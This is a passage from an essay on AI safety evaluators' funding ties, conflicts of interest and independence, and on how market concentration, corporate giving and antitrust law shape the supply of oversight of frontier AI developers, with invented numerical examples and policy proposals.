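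Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman also mentions Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded AIUC, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman made the post's map of such ties with extensive help from AI, and invites readers to report mistakes.

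Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity funded by oil investors paying the groups that inspect oil companies. Few people would trust those inspectors merely because a charity had handled the money. The comparison is persuasive about how the arrangement looks, but it leaves out a difference in motive. Many of AI's donors began funding safety research because they thought the technology might be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies funded research mainly to protect sales.

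Bak-Coleman questions whether the public can reasonably trust the arrangement, but does not accuse anyone of changing a result. METR's own policy provides a standard for judging this, which is whether an outsider who knew everything about a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator can fail that test even if all its findings are correct.

Other reporting supports part of this account. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

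In a social media post, Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, made the much stronger accusation that METR depends financially on Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, which Bass valued at more than $7 billion. METR's published list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. The list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it can't rule out an indirect connection, but it does not support the claim that Anthropic effectively has METR on its payroll.

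### How the evaluators answer

METR had adopted several protections before Bak-Coleman wrote. It refuses money from AI companies and has tightened its rules on gifts from their employees. Barnes wrote in the earlier appeal that METR would accept gifts from these employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all gifts that AI companies' employees make or direct, which excludes Anthropic's founders while they work there. It is less clear whether the rule covers a founder's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR on their own.

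Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lets Apollo accept payment from the companies it evaluates, unless the amount depends on the result. Apollo refuses separate grants or investments from those companies, and it removes staff from work on any company in which they have a financial interest. METR's policy protects it better from client pressure, while Apollo's makes it less dependent on donors. Neither policy keeps an evaluator from worrying about access to models, as Barnes acknowledged by listing free use of models among METR's conflicting incentives.

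As for the personal ties, METR told Curi that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them. These are good reasons to hire former employees of AI companies, but weaker reasons to let someone lead an investigation into a close relative's organisation, because one person can usually step aside even in a small field.

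Evaluators' best defence for taking money from people with a stake in AI may be that few others are willing to pay. The Forum wants funding that continues after an unflattering report, but the governments that could provide it spend little. Many evaluators would have to shrink or close if they refused money from developers, developers' employees and everyone who owns AI shares. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage said that selling shares to the public might push companies to hire auditors, since investors could sue if the share price fell after a company had neglected auditing. But that would bring evaluators more money from the companies they judge.

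Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The fund would resemble the central pool in the Gujarat trial if outsiders chose the evaluators, but the article proposes that it be started by the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers run.

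### What would count as evidence of influence

The financial ties are real, but they do not show that donors have changed any findings. The most convincing evidence would come from a change in funding, like the one that exposed the bias in S&P's bond ratings. If an evaluator became gentler towards a company after the evaluator's main donor bought shares in that company, and other evaluators did not, the change would be hard to explain without donor influence. To check for this, researchers would need the date and amount of each large donor's gifts, which METR's list does not include.

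Someone could record who funded each evaluator in the reports collected by the Belfer Center researchers, then compare how often evaluators with and without conflicted donors criticised the same companies. About 19 per cent of the 1,120 findings in these reports were adverse. To detect a fall in that share from 20 to 10 per cent among evaluators with conflicted donors, a study would need roughly 200 findings in each group. To detect a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, it would need about 900 in each, more than the collection contains. Findings in the same report are often related, so a study would need even more than these figures. The existing data could therefore reveal a large bias but would probably miss a modest one.

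METR's own standard would be easier to test. Researchers could give the same report to two randomly assigned groups of readers, tell only one group about the donors and staff ties, and ask both how much they trust it. This would measure the loss of trust that concerns Bak-Coleman, whether or not the report was biased.

The clearest known problem involves a client rather than a donor. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics. In *What is Epoch?*, Epoch admits that it made a mistake in how it disclosed this funding, and says people had less confidence in OpenAI's scores because no other AI company had access to the benchmark. Epoch has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give companies equal access. OpenAI gained an advantage over its rivals as the payer, though the episode does not show that Epoch altered a score.

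Some evidence points the other way. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its warning threshold within weeks of starting work there. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion. An evaluator that feared losing OpenAI's goodwill would have had good reason not to complain. But these are only two cases, and nobody outside an evaluator can count the criticisms it decided not to publish.

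The critics also disagree about which way the evaluators are biased. Bass thinks the evaluators' warnings exaggerate the danger, which helps Anthropic by making its models seem powerful and encouraging rules that suit it. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction, argues that evaluations have ended up helping the companies. If alarming and reassuring reports both count as proof of influence, no report could be evidence against it. To test for bias fairly, critics would have to say in advance which findings they expect a conflicted evaluator to get wrong, and then have someone with different donors repeat the work.

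## How market concentration raises the supply of oversight and weakens its independence

Someone with different donors has to repeat an evaluator's work to find out whether its donors influenced it. That gets harder as more of an industry's money is held by a few companies and their shareholders. But those companies are the most likely to pass Olson's test, because a company with a large share of the market keeps a large share of the benefit when AI becomes safer. Concentration can therefore increase the amount of oversight while giving the companies that pay for it more control over it.

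### A merger in the invented example

Suppose two AI companies with budgets of $100 million each share their oversight with the nine small organisations with $10 million each, and all eleven want the same oversight. As before, two payers of this size give $11.1 million each, or $22.2 million in total, and the small organisations pay nothing.

If the two companies merge, the new one has $200 million and no other funder to rely on, so it spends a fifth of its budget, $40 million, on oversight. The best level for the whole group is a fifth of all the budgets, 0.2 × (200 + 90), or $58 million. The merger therefore raises oversight spending from 38 per cent of the best level to 69 per cent without increasing the group's total budget. Each small organisation would be willing to give up about $1.4 million of its own spending for the extra oversight.

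Dividing the same $200 million among more companies has the opposite effect. With n equal companies, the total in millions of dollars is

40/(0.2 + 0.8n).

| Companies sharing $200 million | Budget of each | Oversight supplied | Share of the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $40 million | 69 per cent |
| 2 | $100 million | $22.2 million | 38 per cent |
| 4 | $50 million | $11.8 million | 20 per cent |
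| 10 | $20 million | $4.9 million | 8 per cent |

All this assumes that the companies want the oversight their users want. If they want oversight only of dangers they also fear, as in the earlier example with two kinds of oversight, the merger still raises spending on that oversight from $22.2 million to $40 million, but spending on scrutiny of the companies stays at $1.2 million. If the merged company disliked that scrutiny as much as the large organisation did in that example, it would pay up to $19.9 million to stop it from rising to $10 million. Two separate companies would also want to stop it, but each would rather the other paid for the lobbying. A merger removes this free-riding on lobbying as well as the free-riding on oversight.

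### How concentrated the industry is

Computing power is the easiest part of the industry to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These shares are approximate because the data omit some owners. Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it from chips Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

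The companies that own the chips do not always train the leading models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the top developers were not using most of the world's AI computing power but might take a much larger share within a few years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

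A lead in models is also much less secure than a lead in chips. Rivals are about four months behind the best closed models, according to the Epoch AI newsletter. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a UK AISI estimate that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking ability. A new developer could therefore catch up fairly quickly, though it would probably have to rent its computers from one of the five big owners.

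The industry is concentrated, but no single company dominates it. In the invented example, five equal companies would supply $9.5 million of oversight, about a sixth of the best level. If AI companies behave like that, oversight in the present market loses some of the independence it would have with many small payers, yet receives less money than a single dominant company would provide.

### What a dominant developer controls

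In a market with five similar developers, an evaluator that offends one can still study the other four. If there are only two, it loses half its work. An engineer who wants to report a hidden accident also has fewer other employers to turn to when there are two companies instead of five.

Market concentration also leaves outsiders with fewer companies to compare. METR could report that Anthropic had removed evidence, and readers could compare that with the terms OpenAI gave its own evaluators. If only one company trained frontier models, nobody would know how much access a more willing company might have allowed.

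A dominant developer would also have more political influence. A government whose hospitals and armed forces relied on one company's models would find it hard to suspend those models, even after a serious accident, and would depend on the company to explain what had gone wrong. A monopoly would have this power whether it was run well or badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

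### Corporate gifts and advice to regulators

A large company's money can also affect organisations that do not work for it. American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making it final. Officials may trust a charity's comment more than a company's, because the charity has no profits at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from foundations linked to America's largest companies.

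A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. This is a relative increase, so a 1 per cent chance would become 1.76 per cent. The result holds when each company-nonprofit pair is compared with itself at other times, so a lasting shared interest cannot explain it. For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently supported also commented on the same rule.

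The company's and grantee's comments were also more alike than other comments on the same rule, and most alike in the year after a gift. The similarity did not come from using the same words to argue opposite sides. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or a company may look for nonprofits that already agree with it and fund them so they can speak at the right moment. The second explanation reflects better on the nonprofits, but a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will still mistake a group the company chose to fund for an independent one. Either explanation could fit an example from the paper, in which Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association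 had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it described the evidence as "unclear".

This evidence is about comments on rules and may not apply to test results, which are harder for an evaluator to reword. Companies also did not make their gifts at random, so a company may have given money just when a new shared concern arose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that politics may motivate 6.3 per cent of charitable giving by large American companies. Most gifts probably have other purposes, but the politically motivated share is still 2.5 times what companies give through political action committees. An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, avoids this problem but may still have donors who own shares in developers.

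Concentration makes such influence more damaging. Suppose five groups advise a regulator and each is independently right 70 per cent of the time. The majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If all five depend on one donor and give the same advice, they are right only as often as a single group, while the regulator believes it has heard five independent opinions. Donors with opposing interests would preserve some of the disagreement that makes five opinions more useful than one.

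### Safety rules that keep rivals out

A large company may want a safety rule because it hurts smaller rivals. A law that requires every developer to buy tests and audits costing $5 million a year could have this effect.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of its own tests | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05 per cent | 10 per cent |
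| Cost if both pay in proportion to revenue | $9.95 million | $50,000 |

If the small developer's profit was 8 per cent of its revenue, the cost of the tests turns that profit into a loss, and the developer may close. Suppose the large developer then wins half of the small developer's customers, worth $25 million in sales, and keeps 40 per cent of that as profit. It gains $10 million, twice what its own tests cost, even if the tests find nothing useful. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

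A fine set in dollars also weighs more heavily on small developers. A draft federal bill discussed in June 2026 would charge frontier developers $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That would be 2 per cent of the small developer's revenue, if the bill covered it, and 0.01 per cent of the large one's. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the bill's audits and data-sharing could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets.

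李 reports that some people in the industry also fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say in its standards. These developers might be unable to follow some rules however much they spent. A company can watch for misuse and block it when its model runs on its own computers, but not when it has published the model and others run it on theirs. A standard that required constant monitoring would in effect ban open models, which would benefit the companies that sell closed ones.

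Such a standard might still be justified, because a rule that protects established companies from rivals can also protect the public. Just Security points out that users can cheaply undo the training that makes an open model refuse dangerous requests.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. New York's law, for instance, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which tests costing $5 million would take less than 1 per cent of revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because rivals are only months behind the leaders and a company with few customers could release a model nearly as capable as the best. SAFA would use capability instead, which would cover that company but could also impose costs it can't afford.

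Having developers pay in proportion to revenue avoids this choice. The small developer in the table would pay about $50,000 and have its model tested just as thoroughly. The large one would pay almost twice the cost of its own tests, and the rule would no longer help it drive out rivals.

### When competition leaves no time for testing

Breaking up large developers would not necessarily improve oversight either, because close competition can make caution too expensive. Suppose one more month of testing would save a developer $50 million in expected accident costs. If the developer has no close rival, most customers wait for the new model and the delay costs only $20 million, so it runs the tests. If a rival is ready to launch, the delay costs $200 million in lost customers, so the developer skips the tests.

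If both companies waited, each would lose $20 million and save $50 million. Both would therefore welcome an agreement, but neither can afford to wait alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives a real example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause the training of their most advanced models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Anthropic has since said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that stopping alone would mainly change which developer was ahead.

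But competition rewards care in some markets. A company has a strong reason to test if an accident would send its customers to a safer rival. A monopolist lacks that reason because its customers have nowhere else to go. If $40 million of the $50 million in accident costs came from departing customers, a monopolist would save only $10 million by testing and would skip the tests too. The argument for concentration is strongest when accidents are expensive because of lawsuits, repairs or new laws, since a monopolist would still bear those costs.

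### What competitors may agree

The agreement that both companies in the example want might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements among competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court might treat a joint pause as one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to bring products to market.

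A court may reject safety as a defense even when it weighs benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends largely on how the companies arrange it. A company that stops by itself has made no agreement. If several companies sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, they have a better defence than if they promise one another to stop. Notice to rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for leaving would make a pause credible, but they would also help prove that an agreement existed. Defendants could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage they caused.

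Shared testing standards are less risky than a pause, because they don't have to limit what anyone sells. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A body such as SAFA would take a greater risk if its members also agreed to hold back any model that failed the tests.

Uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation that courts might well allow. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's.

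In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption called the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and assistance about listed risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

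If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that almost nothing else had motivated them. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Google endorsed the bill and mentioned the need to collaborate on standards and benchmarks.

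The bill would keep the companies' notices secret from the public, which weakens it as a means of oversight. A customer or small developer harmed by a joint delay might never learn the official reason for it. The bill also states that sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat that list for agreements to delay, where it relies on the companies' duty to prove their purpose.

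Supporters point to cybersecurity, where in 2015 Congress passed a similar exemption for sharing information. The federal agencies had already said they would not object to such sharing, but their statement could not prevent lawsuits by private parties or states. Just Security published the fullest version of this argument, though it was written by people who advised the sponsors on the bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

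In September, Amodei called for rivals to be allowed to slow down together, and the response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October the administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

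Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance because developers' own incentives had proved inadequate. Felstead notes that such a law would remove most of the legal problem, since companies that stop because a statute requires it have not conspired. The law would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

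### How to tell the two effects apart

How a company chooses to pay for safety tests shows more about its motives than how much it spends, because it would spend more as it grew whether it wanted better oversight or more control. A developer that mainly wants the tests done should be willing to pay a revenue-based fee to a body it does not control. If it insists on choosing its own auditor, or supports costly rules but opposes help for small developers, it probably also wants control or protection from rivals. A company could have honest doubts about a particular fee, so its responses to several proposals would be better evidence than one refusal.

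It also matters what is tested. If a growing developer pays for twice as many tests of whether its models could help someone build weapons, but allows no more examination of its own conduct, its growth has increased the supply of oversight without making it more independent. It would be better evidence of independence if evaluators gained access to more of the developer's records, published with fewer redactions and continued to evaluate the developer after a harsh report.

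Researchers could judge a safety rule by tracking how often accidents happen and whether small developers stay in business. If small developers close and accidents are no rarer among the remaining companies, the rule has probably helped those companies more than the public. If companies jointly delayed their work, researchers could check whether they resumed it once independent tests showed that the danger had passed, and whether prices rose during the delay. There are too few frontier developers for firm statistical conclusions, so researchers would rely heavily on detailed records of individual cases.

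Researchers could use the method in *Hall of Mirrors* to check whether nonprofits that comment on AI rules move closer to a developer's position in the year after the developer gives them money. The method needs only the dates of gifts and the texts of public comments. The original study used the tax returns of corporate foundations, which Anthropic's planned fund will not have to file. Unless Anthropic publishes the date and amount of each gift, nobody will be able to repeat the study for what may become one of the largest sources of AI money.
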